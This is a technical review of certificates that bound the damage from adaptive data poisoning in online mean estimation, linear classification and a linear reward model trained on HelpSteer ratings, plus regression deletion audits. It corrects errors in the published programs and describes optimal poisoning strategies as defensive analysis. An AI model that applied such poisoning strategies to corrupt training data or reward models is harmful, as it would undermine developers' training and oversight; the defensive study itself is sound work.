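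The best λ measures how much future damage the adversary can expect from each θ, relative to some reference point. A fall in expected future damage then offsets a high loss now, and at the adversary's best z the expression inside the supremum has the same value for every θ, which is the true worst case. With a poorer λ, the expression is higher at some θ than at others, and the certificate must be at least as large as its highest value.

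Whether some λ always reaches the true value depends on strong duality. *Linear Programming Formulation of Long Run Average Optimal Control Problem* (2018) notes that a duality gap cannot occur with finitely many states and actions but can in infinite-dimensional programs. *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves there is no gap for the analogous bounds on differential equations. In practice, the larger difficulty is that we cannot search over all functions and must pick a family for which the supremum is computable.

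### The certificate for mean estimation

The learner who estimates a mean updates by

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ + ηBwₜ,

where η is the learning rate and wₜ is standard Gaussian noise. The learner adds the noise deliberately as a possible defence, and its covariance before scaling by η² is S = BBᵀ. Clean points are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Poisoned points must satisfy ‖z − μ‖² ≤ r, so √r is the radius of the feasible set, which is the sphere filter with an oracle centroid. The loss is ‖θ − μ‖².

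For simplicity, we measure θ and z from μ, so μ = 0. Bose and colleagues take λ to be quadratic, λ(θ) = θᵀAθ + bᵀθ. In these coordinates, reversing the signs of θ, z and b leaves the problem unchanged, so b and −b give the same bound. The bound is convex in b, so b = 0 is at least as good as any other choice.

Averaging λ over the next update gives

E[λ(θ′)] = (1 − η)²θᵀAθ + 2εη(1 − η)θᵀAz + εη²zᵀAz + (1 − ε)η² tr(AΣ) + η² tr(AS),

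where tr denotes the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The certificate for a fixed A is the supremum of this expression plus θᵀθ − θᵀAθ, subject to r − zᵀz ≥ 0. Adding ν(r − zᵀz) with a multiplier ν ≥ 0 and dropping the constraint leaves

−[θ; z]ᵀ D [θ; z] + (1 − ε)η² tr(AΣ) + η² tr(AS) + νr,

with

D = [(1 − (1 − η)²)A − I, −εη(1 − η)A; −εη(1 − η)A, νI − εη²A].

If D has a negative eigenvalue, the supremum over θ and z is +∞. If D ⪰ 0, it is attained at θ = z = 0, and only the constant terms remain. The certificate is therefore the SDP

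minimize (1 − ε)η² tr(AΣ) + η² tr(AS) + νr over A and ν ≥ 0, subject to D ⪰ 0.

The printed theorem has two sign errors. The lower-right block should contain +νI, not −νI, and the value when D is not positive semidefinite should be +∞, not −∞. The upper-left block forces A to have only positive eigenvalues. With −νI, the lower-right block would then have only negative eigenvalues, so no A would satisfy D ⪰ 0 and the printed bound would be −∞ for every problem.

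For a fixed quadratic λ, the dual obtained by introducing ν is exact by the S-lemma, because there is only one quadratic constraint and z = 0 satisfies it strictly. Any gap comes from restricting λ to quadratics.

The SDP also reduces to a quadratic equation. For a fixed ν, the condition D ⪰ 0 confines each eigenvalue of A to the same interval, and the objective rises with A, so the best A is a multiple of the identity. Minimizing over that multiple and ν gives a certificate of s², where s is the positive solution of

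(2 − η)s² = 2ε(1 − η)√r·s + η[εr + (1 − ε) tr Σ + tr S].

### A worked example in one dimension

Let the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, let |z| ≤ 2 (so r = 4), let η = ε = 0.1, and add no noise. The SDP is then to minimize 0.009A + 4ν subject to

[0.19A − 1, −0.009A; −0.009A, ν − 0.001A] ⪰ 0.

The solution is A ≈ 7.06 and ν ≈ 0.0189, which gives a certificate of 0.139. Since λ(θ) = 7.06θ² is lowest at 0, the finite-run bound implies that a learner who starts at the true mean has an average expected error of at most 0.139 over any number of steps T. Starting at a distance of 1 from the true mean adds at most 7.06/T, which is less than 0.01 after 710 steps.

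Without an adversary, the learner's long-run squared error is η/(2 − η) ≈ 0.053, because it keeps reacting to the noise in the latest points. An adversary that cannot see θ does best by always sending z = 2, which moves the mean of θ to 0.2 and raises its variance to 0.066, for a squared error of 0.04 + 0.066 = 0.106.

An adversary who sees θ does better by sending 2 when θ is positive and −2 when it is negative. This rule is optimal because, over any number of remaining steps, the largest total damage starting from θ is a convex function of θ with the same value at θ and −θ. Such a function never decreases as θ moves away from zero, so the adversary should always push θ outwards. Under this attack, the average of |θ| is about 0.29 and the squared error is about 0.12.

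| One-dimensional example | Long-run squared error |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.053 |
| Attack that always sends 2 | 0.106 |
| Best attack that sees θ | about 0.12 |
| Quadratic certificate | 0.139 |

Comparing the certificate with the constant attack alone would make the certificate look about twice as loose as it is, because roughly half of the difference between 0.106 and 0.139 is damage that an adversary who can see the parameters can actually cause.

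### Where the quadratic loses precision

In the stationary regime, E[θ²] is the same before and after an update. Writing out the update gives

0.19·E[θ²] = 0.018·E[θz] + 0.001·E[z²] + 0.009,

where z is the adversary's choice. Since |z| ≤ 2, the right-hand side is at most 0.036·E|θ| + 0.013, with equality for the attack that always pushes outwards. Up to this point nothing has been lost.

The quadratic certificate knows nothing about E|θ| beyond its relation to E[θ²]. It therefore replaces E|θ| with √E[θ²], which is never smaller. With s² = E[θ²], the inequality becomes

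0.19s² ≤ 0.036s + 0.013,

and the largest s that satisfies it is 0.373, whose square is 0.139. The SDP is the Lagrangian dual of maximizing s² under this inequality, with A as the multiplier, which is why the two values agree.

The replacement would be exact if |θ| always equalled 0.373. But clean points keep moving θ, and under the best attack E|θ| is about 0.29 while √E[θ²] is about 0.35.

The error should shrink in higher dimensions, where the same argument replaces E‖θ‖ with √(E‖θ‖²). For a Gaussian vector centred at zero with equal variance in every direction, E‖θ‖ is 80% of √(E‖θ‖²) in one dimension and 99% in twenty. If a few directions dominate the variance, the error shrinks less.

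A richer λ also helps. In the example, λ(θ) = 6.8θ² + 0.45|θ| lowers the certificate from 0.139 to 0.132. The S-lemma doesn't apply to the absolute value, so one has to check the supremum over θ numerically, which is easy in one dimension but not in many. Higher-degree polynomials are another option. The 2017 work on differential equations uses larger SDPs to find polynomial auxiliary functions, which play the role of λ.

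Control theorists have used quadratic functions this way for some time. *Performance bounds for linear stochastic control* (Wang and Boyd, 2009) gives a lower bound on the average cost of any controller for a linear system with random noise and restricted inputs. The controller minimizes a cost, whereas the poisoner maximizes a loss, but the quadratic function, the multipliers and the resulting SDP are otherwise much the same. In three examples, the best controller they tried had an average cost 7%, 18% and 36% above the bound. The largest gap was for a system of six masses connected by springs.

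The quadratic function from the bound can also be used to design a policy. Wang and Boyd used it to tune a simple linear controller on the six-mass system, and the cost fell from 270 to 71. A poisoner can similarly send whichever z maximizes λ(θ′). For mean estimation, this z is the feasible point that pushes θ directly away from μ, which is the optimal attack in one dimension.

*Approximate Dynamic Programming via Iterated Bellman Inequalities*, by Wang, O'Donoghue and Boyd, improves such bounds for discounted costs, where later steps count for less. It links several quadratics in a repeating chain, each bounding the next step's costs through the next quadratic in the chain. The chain does not help with a long-run average. If λ₁, …, λ_M satisfy the one-step inequality in a cycle with constants c₁, …, c_M, averaging the inequalities shows that the single quadratic (λ₁ + … + λ_M)/M already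 achieves the average of those constants.

### A filter centred on the learner's estimate

A learner who does not know μ cannot enforce ‖z − μ‖² ≤ r. They could instead reject points too far from their current estimate, but then the poison can move the filter, as it did with the sphere and slab filters.

The same method covers this case, because ‖z − θ‖² ≤ r is still a single quadratic constraint on θ and z. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the filter accepts poisoned points within 2 of θ and never rejects a clean point. Writing z = θ + δ with |δ| ≤ 2, the stationarity inequality becomes

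0.171s² ≤ 0.04s + 0.013,

and the certificate rises from 0.139 to 0.173. The adversary gains because a poisoned point no longer pulls θ back towards the feasible set's fixed centre. The clean points still do, so the drift remains bounded.

### Using the certificate to choose the defence

A certificate that is cheap to compute can also guide the choice of a learner's settings. Let φ stand for the settings, such as the learning rate or the covariance of the added noise. Bose and colleagues choose φ to minimize

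E[clean loss(φ) + κ · certificate(φ)],

where κ sets how much the learner cares about attacks. Since an online learner does not know the clean distribution in advance, the expectation is over a collection of distributions that resemble the one it will face. This is a form of meta-learning, which means using earlier tasks to configure a learner for a new one.

For mean estimation, Bose and colleagues fix η and optimize the noise covariance S. Each training distribution i has its own Aᵢ, bᵢ and νᵢ. The certificate is convex in these variables when S is fixed, and linear in S when these variables are fixed. It is not jointly convex, because the term η² tr(AᵢS) multiplies two unknown matrices. They therefore alternate between solving for the certificates with S fixed and updating S with the certificates fixed. In general, such a method may stop at a local minimum.

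With the signs corrected, however, the answer is always S = 0. Because D ⪰ 0, every Aᵢ has only positive eigenvalues, so tr(AᵢS) is positive for any nonzero noise covariance S. Adding noise therefore raises both the certificate and the clean loss. The alternating method would set S to zero the first time it updates S, and this is the global minimum even though the problem is nonconvex.

The largest damage the adversary can still do is a convex function of θ, and averaging a convex function over zero-mean noise never lowers it. Noise therefore cannot reduce this learner's true worst-case error against the best adversary, so a loose certificate does not explain the result above.

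The formula for the clean loss needs a correction as well. Bose and colleagues give it as η² tr S, which counts only the noise added in the latest step. Noise from earlier steps and the randomness of the clean data also remain in θ, and the correct value is

η/(2 − η) · tr(Σ + S).

With no added noise, the printed formula gives zero, but the clean error in the one-dimensional example is 0.053. This mistake matters less than the signs for choosing S, because terms without S do not affect the choice and the different factor in front of tr S has the same effect as a different κ.

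### The 20-dimensional experiment

Bose and colleagues tested the defence on mean estimation in 20 dimensions. To choose S, they drew ten random Gaussians, with means from a standard Gaussian and covariances from an inverse Wishart distribution. They then measured the squared error on 50 new Gaussians drawn in the same way, against an adversary who adapts to the learner. One learner added no noise, another added noise with equal variance in every direction, and a third could add noise with any covariance. They report that their defence did much better than training without one across a range of learning rates and poisoned fractions.

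This result is hard to reconcile with the corrected mathematics, under which adding no noise is optimal. The certificate also depends on S only through its trace, so shaping the noise should do no better than spreading the same total variance evenly. The program as printed has no feasible solution, so the code presumably solved a different one.

The choice of attack might explain some of the improvement. Noise can disrupt a particular attack, such as one that works only while θ stays close to a planned path, even though it cannot help against the best attack. The paper calls its simulated adversary "best responding" but does not specify how the adversary computes its response. If the attack was suboptimal, the experiment shows only that noise helps against that attack.

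### Lowering the learning rate

The learning rate affects the worst case. In the one-dimensional example, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the certificate from 0.139 to 0.052. The constant attack then achieves 0.046, so the certificate is also much tighter. A slow learner averages over many points, which leaves less random movement in θ, so an adversary gains little by reacting to it. As η approaches zero, the certificate and the attack's value both approach (ε√r)² = 0.04, which no learning rate removes. This is the squared shift in the mean of the data when every poisoned point lies at the same edge of the feasible set.

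Both the clean loss and the certificate fall as η falls, so a learner who tuned η by the long-run criterion alone would make it as small as possible. But a smaller η increases the effect of the starting error on the finite-run bound. At η = 0.01 the optimal A is about 89 instead of 7, so starting at a distance of 1 from the mean adds as much as 89/T to the bound on the average error. After 1,000 steps the bound is about 0.141, compared with 0.146 at η = 0.1, and over shorter runs η = 0.1 gives the better bound.

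## An adaptive adversary against online linear classification

The second certificate from Bose and colleagues covers a linear classifier trained on a stream of points. It uses the same bound as the certificate for mean estimation, in which any function λ of the parameters gives an upper bound on the adversary's long-run loss. The hinge loss complicates the supremum because a point contributes to the model's update only if its margin is at most 1. Each clean point therefore adds a binary variable, and the certificate must relax all of these variables to become an SDP.

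### The learner's update

Let z = yx be a point's features multiplied by its label, so that θᵀz is its margin. Every z has length at most 1. The learner takes gradient steps on the hinge loss plus the penalty (σ/2)‖θ‖², which gives the update

θ′ = τθ + ηz if θᵀz ≤ 1, and θ′ = τθ otherwise, with τ = 1 − ση.

With probability ε, the adversary, who sees θ, chooses the incoming point, which may be any z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Otherwise the stream draws one of N clean points z₁, …, z_N at random. The adversary wants a high average hinge loss on the clean points.

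The penalty keeps the model bounded without any projection step. If ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/σ and ση ≤ 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖θ′‖ ≤ (1 − ση)/σ + η = 1/σ,

so a learner who starts within this radius never leaves it, whatever the adversary sends.

The true limit on the model's length is usually much smaller than the certificate's limit. A point contributes to the update only if θᵀz ≤ 1, so every update satisfies ‖θ′‖² ≤ τ²‖θ‖² + 2ητ + η². For small η, the right-hand side is below ‖θ‖² whenever ‖θ‖ exceeds about 1/√σ. With σ = 0.01, the length therefore settles at about 10 or less, while the certificate allows up to 100.

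### The supremum to bound

Take λ(θ) = θᵀAθ + bᵀθ. If a point z pulls on the model, it changes λ(θ′) by

g(θ, z) = 2ητθᵀAz + η²zᵀAz + ηbᵀz.

Let u be 1 if the poisoned point has θᵀz ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise, and let qᵢ be the same switch for clean point i. The hinge loss on that point is then qᵢ(1 − θᵀzᵢ), so one switch serves both the update and the loss. For a fixed λ, the certificate is the supremum over ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/σ and ‖z‖ ≤ 1 of

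λ(τθ) − λ(θ) + εu·g(θ, z) + (1/N) Σ qᵢ[(1 − ε)g(θ, zᵢ) + 1 − θᵀzᵢ].

If the adversary cared about other data, the target points would need switches of their own.

### From switches to a quadratic problem

Bose and colleagues first remove u by splitting the problem into two cases. If the poisoned point causes no update, z drops out of the objective. If it causes an update, u equals 1 and the problem gains the constraint θᵀz ≤ 1. The theorem bounds each case with its own A and b and takes the larger bound.

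This needs a justification that the paper does not give, because the bound on the long-run loss requires a single λ that works for both cases. The split turns out to be harmless. The point z = 0 satisfies θᵀz ≤ 1 and leaves the model as it would be without an update, so for every λ the update case has at least as high a supremum as the other case. The same holds after the relaxations below. One can therefore skip the no-update case and solve a single program. (The theorem and its proof also swap the names of the two cases.)

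The next step writes the clean switches as binary variables, using big-M constraints. Since |θᵀzᵢ| ≤ 1/σ, the constraints

1 − θᵀzᵢ ≤ (1 + 1/σ)qᵢ and 1 − θᵀzᵢ ≥ −(1 + 1/σ)(1 − qᵢ)

force qᵢ = 1 when the margin is below 1 and qᵢ = 0 when it is above 1. The problem is now a mixed-integer program with N binary variables, and Bose and colleagues relax it by letting each qᵢ take any value from 0 to 1.

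The objective still contains the products qᵢθ. The relaxation replaces each product with an auxiliary vector wᵢ and constrains each coordinate of wᵢ with the McCormick envelope, using the bounds −1/σ and 1/σ on the corresponding coordinate of θ. The objective is then linear in the qᵢ and wᵢ, and its only nonlinear part is a quadratic in θ and z, which is generally not concave.

### The dual and its ten groups of multipliers

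Lagrangian duality bounds this last problem. The multipliers belong to the following constraints, where inequalities between vectors hold coordinate by coordinate:

| Multiplier | Constraint | Number of multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| ν₁ᵢ | θᵀzᵢ + (1 + 1/σ)qᵢ ≥ 1 | N |
| ν₂ᵢ | θᵀzᵢ + (1 + 1/σ)qᵢ ≤ 2 + 1/σ | N |
| ν₃ᵢ | wᵢ ≥ −qᵢ/σ | Nd |
| ν₄ᵢ | wᵢ ≥ θ − (1 − qᵢ)/σ | Nd |
| ν₅ᵢ | wᵢ ≤ qᵢ/σ | Nd |
| ν₆ᵢ | wᵢ ≤ θ + (1 − qᵢ)/σ | Nd |
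| ν₇ᵢ | qᵢ ≤ 1 | N |
| ν₈ | ‖θ‖² ≤ 1/σ² | 1 |
| ν₉ | 2θᵀz ≤ 2 | 1 |
| ν₁₀ | ‖z‖² ≤ 1 | 1 |

The condition qᵢ ≥ 0 needs no multiplier because the constraints for ν₃ᵢ and ν₅ᵢ imply it. Adding each constraint times its multiplier to the objective gives a function that is linear in qᵢ and wᵢ. Its supremum is finite only if their coefficients are zero:

(1 + 1/σ)(ν₁ᵢ − ν₂ᵢ) + sum(ν₃ᵢ + ν₅ᵢ − ν₄ᵢ − ν₆ᵢ)/σ − ν₇ᵢ + [1 + (1 − ε)(η²zᵢᵀAzᵢ + ηbᵀzᵢ)]/N = 0

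ν₃ᵢ + ν₄ᵢ − ν₅ᵢ − ν₆ᵢ + [2(1 − ε)ητAzᵢ − zᵢ]/N = 0,

where sum(·) adds up the entries of a vector. The terms in θ and z form the quadratic −[θ; z]ᵀD[θ; z] + 2pᵀ[θ; z], with

D = [(1 − τ²)A + ν₈I, ν₉I − εητA; ν₉I − εητA, ν₁₀I − εη²A]

p = ½[−σηb + Σ((ν₁ᵢ − ν₂ᵢ)zᵢ − ν₄ᵢ + ν₆ᵢ); εηb].

If D has only positive eigenvalues, the supremum of this quadratic is pᵀD⁻¹p. A term of this form is called matrix-fractional, and it is convex in p and D together. By the Schur complement, a new variable h is at least pᵀD⁻¹p exactly when [D, p; pᵀ, h] ⪰ 0. The certificate is therefore the SDP

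minimize h + Σ[−ν₁ᵢ + (2 + 1/σ)ν₂ᵢ + sum(ν₄ᵢ + ν₆ᵢ)/σ + ν₇ᵢ] + ν₈/σ² + 2ν₉ + ν₁₀

over A, b, h and nonnegative multipliers, subject to the two equations for every i and to [D, p; pᵀ, h] ⪰ 0. Since A and b enter every constraint linearly, the program searches for the best quadratic λ and the best multipliers at the same time.

### Errors in the printed program

The program above differs from the published one in two places. The proof in the paper's appendix replaces the second equation with an inequality, on the grounds that the constraints imply wᵢ ≥ 0. They do not, because when qᵢ = 1 the envelope forces wᵢ = θ, and θ can have negative coordinates. The theorem in the main text correctly uses an equality.

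Both versions also leave sum(ν₃ᵢ + ν₅ᵢ)/σ out of the first equation, which makes the printed certificate invalid. Without that term, one can set A = 0, b = 0 and ν₇ᵢ = 1/N, and choose ν₃ᵢ and ν₅ᵢ to satisfy the second equation without changing the objective. The objective is then 1 for every dataset, ε and σ.

A one-dimensional example shows that the loss can exceed 1. Suppose every clean point has z = 0.1, with σ = 0.01, ε = 0.2 and a small learning rate. Once θ is below −1, the strongest poisoned point that still causes an update is z = 1/θ. The model settles where the pull of the poison balances those of the regularizer and the clean data:

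0.2/|θ| = 0.01|θ| + 0.8 × 0.1.

The solution is θ = −2, where the average hinge loss is 1.2. The corrected program gives a certificate of about 1.22, so the relaxation is tight in this example.

### How the program grows

With N clean points in d dimensions, the SDP has

4Nd + 3N + d(d + 3)/2 + 4

variables, (d + 1)N equations, and one matrix constraint of size 2d + 1. The matrix does not grow with the number of points. Most of the variables are multipliers for the McCormick envelopes, which need four for every coordinate of every clean point.

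In their experiments, Bose and colleagues use 30 features and a constant, so d = 31. Using all 13,007 MNIST training images of the digits 1 and 7 as clean points would give the program about 1.65 million variables and 416,000 equations, but its matrix would be only 63 × 63. Sampling fewer clean points makes the program smaller, though the certificate then covers a stream drawn from that sample.

Bose and colleagues write that the analysis extends to classifiers with K classes, because each switch still depends on a linear function of the parameters. The program would be considerably larger. Each clean point needs K − 1 switches, one for every wrong class, and a quadratic λ then also introduces products of two switches, which need their own envelopes. The poisoned point can trigger any subset of its K − 1 switches, so the two cases become up to 2^(K−1) for each label.

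### Where the certificate loses precision

The relaxation can be much looser when the clean data are easy to classify. Suppose every clean point has z = 0.5, with σ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and a small learning rate η. While θ is below 2, the clean points pull it up with a force of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the poison and the regularizer pull it down with forces of at most 0.05 and 0.02. The model therefore keeps returning to θ = 2, where the hinge loss is zero, so the true worst-case value approaches zero as η shrinks, but the certificate is 0.126.

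Almost all of this error comes from the fractional switches. Minimizing over A and b forces the relaxed solution to keep θ steady on average, which it does at θ = −1, with poison at z = −1 and q ≈ 0.084. Every clean point should pull at full strength there, but this switch reduces their pull to 0.04, which, together with the regularizer's 0.01, just balances the poison's 0.05. The relaxed loss is 0.084 × 1.5 = 0.126, while the true hinge loss at θ = −1 is 1.5.

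The big-M constraint permits this because it only requires q ≥ 1.5/101 ≈ 0.015. If q had to be 0 or 1, the function λ(θ) = (0.62/η)(θ − 2)² would certify a loss below 0.001 for learning rates up to 0.001. So restricting λ to quadratics loosens the bound very little here, though it may loosen it more in other problems, as it did for mean estimation.

Two changes would tighten the program without making it much larger. Replacing 1/σ with the more accurate radius 1/√σ in the constraints lowers the certificate in this example to 0.112. Adding the constraint

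qᵢ − zᵢᵀwᵢ ≥ 1 − θᵀzᵢ

lowers it to 0.059, even with the original radius. The left-hand side is the loss that the relaxed problem counts for point i, and the constraint stops it from falling below the true hinge loss.

The McCormick envelope is exact at the solution in this example, because w equals qθ there. In the earlier example with z = 0.1, the envelope contributes to the small gap between 1.2 and 1.22. The relaxed solution in that example has q ≈ 0.98 and θ ≈ −0.8, so qθ is about −0.8, but the envelope allows w ≈ −2.35. The envelope lets w differ from θ by as much as (1 − q)/σ, which is about 1.6 because the switch q is 0.016 below 1 and 1/σ = 100.

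The envelope also becomes looser in higher dimensions because it bounds each coordinate of θ separately. It encloses a ball of radius 1/σ in a box whose corners are √d times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of 5.6 when d = 31. The result also depends on the choice of axes, although the learner's updates do not.

The last possible source of looseness is taking the dual of a nonconvex quadratic problem in θ and z. The S-lemma made this step exact for mean estimation, but it does not apply here because there are three quadratic constraints as well as linear ones on θ, qᵢ and wᵢ. The dual in effect lets the adversary mix several pairs (θ, z) and requires θᵀz ≤ 1 only on average over the mixture. In the example with z = 0.5, this adds no looseness because the relaxed solution is a single pair.

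### A bound on the error rate

The paper's appendix ends with a variant that replaces the hinge loss with the share of misclassified points. It gives each clean point a second switch pᵢ, which should be 1 when θᵀzᵢ < 0 and 0 when θᵀzᵢ > 0, through the constraints

0 ≤ θᵀzᵢ + pᵢ/σ ≤ 1/σ.

When pᵢ can be fractional, these constraints allow any pᵢ up to 1 − σθᵀzᵢ for a correctly classified point. With σ = 0.01 and a margin of 1, such a point can count as 99% misclassified in the relaxed problem. Since margins cannot stay much above 1/√σ, the certificate is never much below 1 − √σ. For the values of σ in the experiments, from 0.003 to 0.06, it cannot certify an error rate much below 75%.

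The hinge-loss certificate bounds the error rate better, because a misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1. In the example with z = 0.5, it limits the long-run error rate to 12.6%. A certificate of 1 or more gives no information about the error rate, and the model θ = 0 already has a hinge loss of 1.

### Experiments on images

Bose and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They passed each image through ResNet18, a neural network pretrained on other images, and kept the 30 directions in which the outputs varied most. They centred the features, added a constant to each vector, and scaled the vectors to length at most 1.

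The certificate therefore covers only the linear classifier on top of a fixed network. It also allows any vector in the unit ball as poison, including vectors that no image would produce. Allowing these vectors can only raise the worst-case value, so part of any gap between the certificate and a real attack may come from them rather than from the relaxation.

They computed certificates for five values of ε from 1% to 5%, five learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.005, and five values of σ from 0.003 to 0.06. They chose the learning rate and σ using a weighted sum of clean loss and certificate, computed on other pairs of classes. For a classifier of 1s and 7s, for example, they used 4 vs 9, 5 vs 8, 3 vs 8 and 0 vs 6. The full grid for these four pairs requires 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 certificates, so the size of each SDP matters.

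Three simulated attackers provided lower bounds. One starts from a random z, takes a single large gradient step to increase the adversarial loss, and projects the result back onto the unit ball. The second takes many small steps instead. The third picks a data point and flips its label. For each ε, Bose and colleagues plotted the most damaging of the three.

The attacks' losses were below the certificates in every case, as valid certificates require, but this would also be true of very loose certificates. The paper shows the comparison only in plots and does not report the size of the gap or estimate how much of it comes from the relaxation. If the plotted certificates came from the program as printed, they are not proven bounds, because of the missing term.

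None of the three attacks accounts for effects on later steps, so they may fall well short of the optimal adversary. A natural fourth attack would use the λ returned by the SDP, as in mean estimation. For a given θ, it would maximize a quadratic over the part of the unit ball where θᵀz ≤ 1. This would show more clearly how much of the gap is due to the certificate.

In their plots, Bose and colleagues also compare certificates computed on the training data with attack losses measured on a separate test set. A certificate therefore bounds those losses only if the two sets are similar.

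The length of the simulation matters too, because the certificate bounds a long-run average. The effect of the model's starting point fades over about 1/(ση) steps, which is between 3,300 and 6.7 million across the grid of settings. At the lowest learning rate, a model that starts at zero can move a distance of at most 0.65 in one pass through the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, so its average loss over that pass would depend heavily on where it started. The paper does not state how many steps the simulations ran.

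### Reward models

The same method can apply to reward models, which score a language model's responses and guide its further training. Developers often fit them to ratings from users. Bose and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset of prompts and responses with human ratings for several qualities. They extracted features with the language model BERT, reduced them to 30 directions as before, and trained one linear reward model for helpfulness and another for correctness.

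Both the certificates and the attacks indicated that the reward model was more vulnerable under poorly chosen settings. Settings chosen using the certificate had lower certificates than arbitrary ones, and the attacks' losses again stayed below the certificates. As with the images, the text gives no figures for the gap.

A low certificate does not guarantee that the reward model ranks responses correctly, because the hinge loss is an odd measure of a reward model's quality. Bose and colleagues rescaled the ratings from 0–4 to the range from −1 to 1 and multiplied each response's features by its rescaled rating y to get z. A response with the middle rating of 2 has z = 0, so its hinge loss is always 1 and it never changes the model. A response rated 3 has y = 1/2, so it reaches zero loss only if its predicted reward is at least 2, while a response rated 4 needs a reward of only 1.

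### Related and later work

The 2025 paper added the hinge-loss certificate. An earlier workshop version, *Certifying robustness to adaptive data poisoning*, illustrated the method on mean estimation. No direct follow-up seems to have tightened the classification certificate or extended it to deep networks, but several papers address related problems.

Sosnin and colleagues keep the switches binary in their mixed-integer program for a single training run, which avoids the loss from fractional switches. That run is deterministic, so an adversary who knows the setup can plan every change in advance and gains nothing by adapting. Bose and colleagues' certificate instead covers streams of any length in which clean and poisoned points arrive at random, and its size does not depend on the number of training steps.

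Another approach learns the function on parameter space from examples instead of restricting it to quadratics. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks* (2025) trains a model on many poisoned datasets with different amounts of perturbation and labels each final set of parameters safe or unsafe by how much test accuracy fell. It then fits a neural network, called a barrier certificate, to separate the two groups. It verifies the result with a statistical bound, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, not with certainty.

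Bose and colleagues suggest something similar for λ. They cite work in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, found Lyapunov functions. Engineers use these functions to prove that a dynamical system is stable. A neural network could generate a λ of any form, but a certificate would still require a proven upper bound on the supremum over θ and z. For the hinge loss, that supremum includes all N switches, so a better λ alone would not remove the error in the example with z = 0.5.

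*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* studies how often the adversary can attack, separating attackers who poison a fixed number of tasks, however long training continues, from those who keep attacking. It also distinguishes attacks that shift the average of the data from attacks that only add variance. The long-run certificate does not distinguish between these cases. If an adversary stops after a fixed number of steps, the long-run average loss equals that of the clean learner, so a useful bound would have to measure the total damage instead.

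## Choosing which rows of a regression to corrupt or delete

An adversary who can suppress or overwrite only a few records has to choose which ones. In a regression with n rows, we can represent this choice by giving each row i a weight wᵢ in {0, 1}, where wᵢ = 1 means the adversary leaves the row alone. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 rows out of 1,000, which is too many to try one by one.

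Deletion is the simpler attack, and it matters even without an adversary. In 2020, Broderick, Giordano and Meager found prominent economic studies whose conclusions reversed after they deleted less than 1% of the data. They chose the rows with a heuristic, which cannot rule out that deleting fewer rows would also reverse the conclusions.

A certificate that bounds the effect of deleting any k rows also covers k rows injected by an adversary. Deleting the injected rows would recover the clean data, so a certificate computed on the data as received bounds how far those rows moved the fit.

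### An exact answer for one feature

With one feature and no intercept, the least-squares slope on the surviving rows is Σwᵢxᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢxᵢ². If some surviving xᵢ is nonzero, the slope is at most t exactly when

Σwᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − txᵢ) ≤ 0.

For a fixed t, the left-hand side is linear in the weights, so the adversary minimizes it by deleting the k rows with the largest values of xᵢ(yᵢ − txᵢ). If the remaining values have a positive sum, no set of k deletions can lower the slope to t.

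Take the rows (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 9), which have a least-squares slope through the origin of 30/12 = 2.5. At t = 1, the four values of x(y − tx) are 0, 0, 0 and 18. Deleting the last row leaves a sum of zero, so one deletion can lower the slope to 1. For any t below 1, the first three values are positive and the fourth is still the largest, so the sum stays positive whichever row is deleted. One deletion therefore cannot lower the slope below 1.

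Allowing fractional weights hardly changes the answer. Lowering the slope to 2 requires deleting two-thirds of the row (3, 9), which rounds up to the correct answer, one row. With one feature, rounding up always gives the correct answer, because each deletion counts equally and the adversary deletes the rows with the largest values first.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) uses Dinkelbach's method to find the lowest slope directly. The method sets t to the current slope, deletes the k rows with the largest values from the full dataset, refits, and repeats until the slope stops falling. Each round takes time proportional to n. In the example, the first round lowers t from 2.5 to 1, and the second confirms that 1 is the minimum.

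The usual heuristic instead ranks rows by their influence at the original fit. For the row (3, 9), whose residual is 1.5, it predicts a change of 3 × 1.5/12 = 0.375, a quarter of the true change. The exact formula for deleting a single row divides this prediction by 1 − h, where h is the row's leverage, its share of Σxᵢ², which is 9/12 here. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) extends this formula to sets of rows.

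The problem can also be solved exactly for a common regression with an intercept, where the only feature is a yes-or-no treatment. The slope is then the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, and the adversary lowers it by deleting the highest outcomes in the treated group and the lowest in the other. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, try every way of splitting the k deletions between the groups, which takes O(n log n) time in total.

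### Why several features make the problem hard

With d features, the fit θ on the surviving rows must satisfy d equations:

Σwᵢxᵢⱼ(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ) = 0 for j = 1, …, d.

The weights now multiply unknown coefficients. One can remove the other features by regressing them out of the response and the feature of interest, but deleting rows changes those regressions too. Konrad and Kuschnig's guarantee of a global optimum therefore applies only when the residuals from those regressions stay fixed.

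Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, look for the fewest deletions that bring one coefficient to zero, allowing fractional weights. This would be a linear program if the other d − 1 coefficients were known, so the difficulty is searching over them. They give an exact algorithm that takes time n^O(d³). They also prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, no algorithm can take time n^o(d).

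Their practical algorithms compute upper and lower bounds on the answer. For the upper bound, they try many values of the other coefficients and solve a linear program for each. For the lower bound, they divide the space of coefficients into regions where no residual changes sign. Within a region, they replace the product of each weight wᵢ and residual rᵢ with a variable gᵢ. If rᵢ is positive, the condition 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 becomes 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ rᵢ, which is linear. The number of surviving rows becomes Σgᵢ/rᵢ, which is nearly linear if the region is small enough that the residuals barely vary. The theory requires roughly n^d regions, so this approach works only for two or three features.

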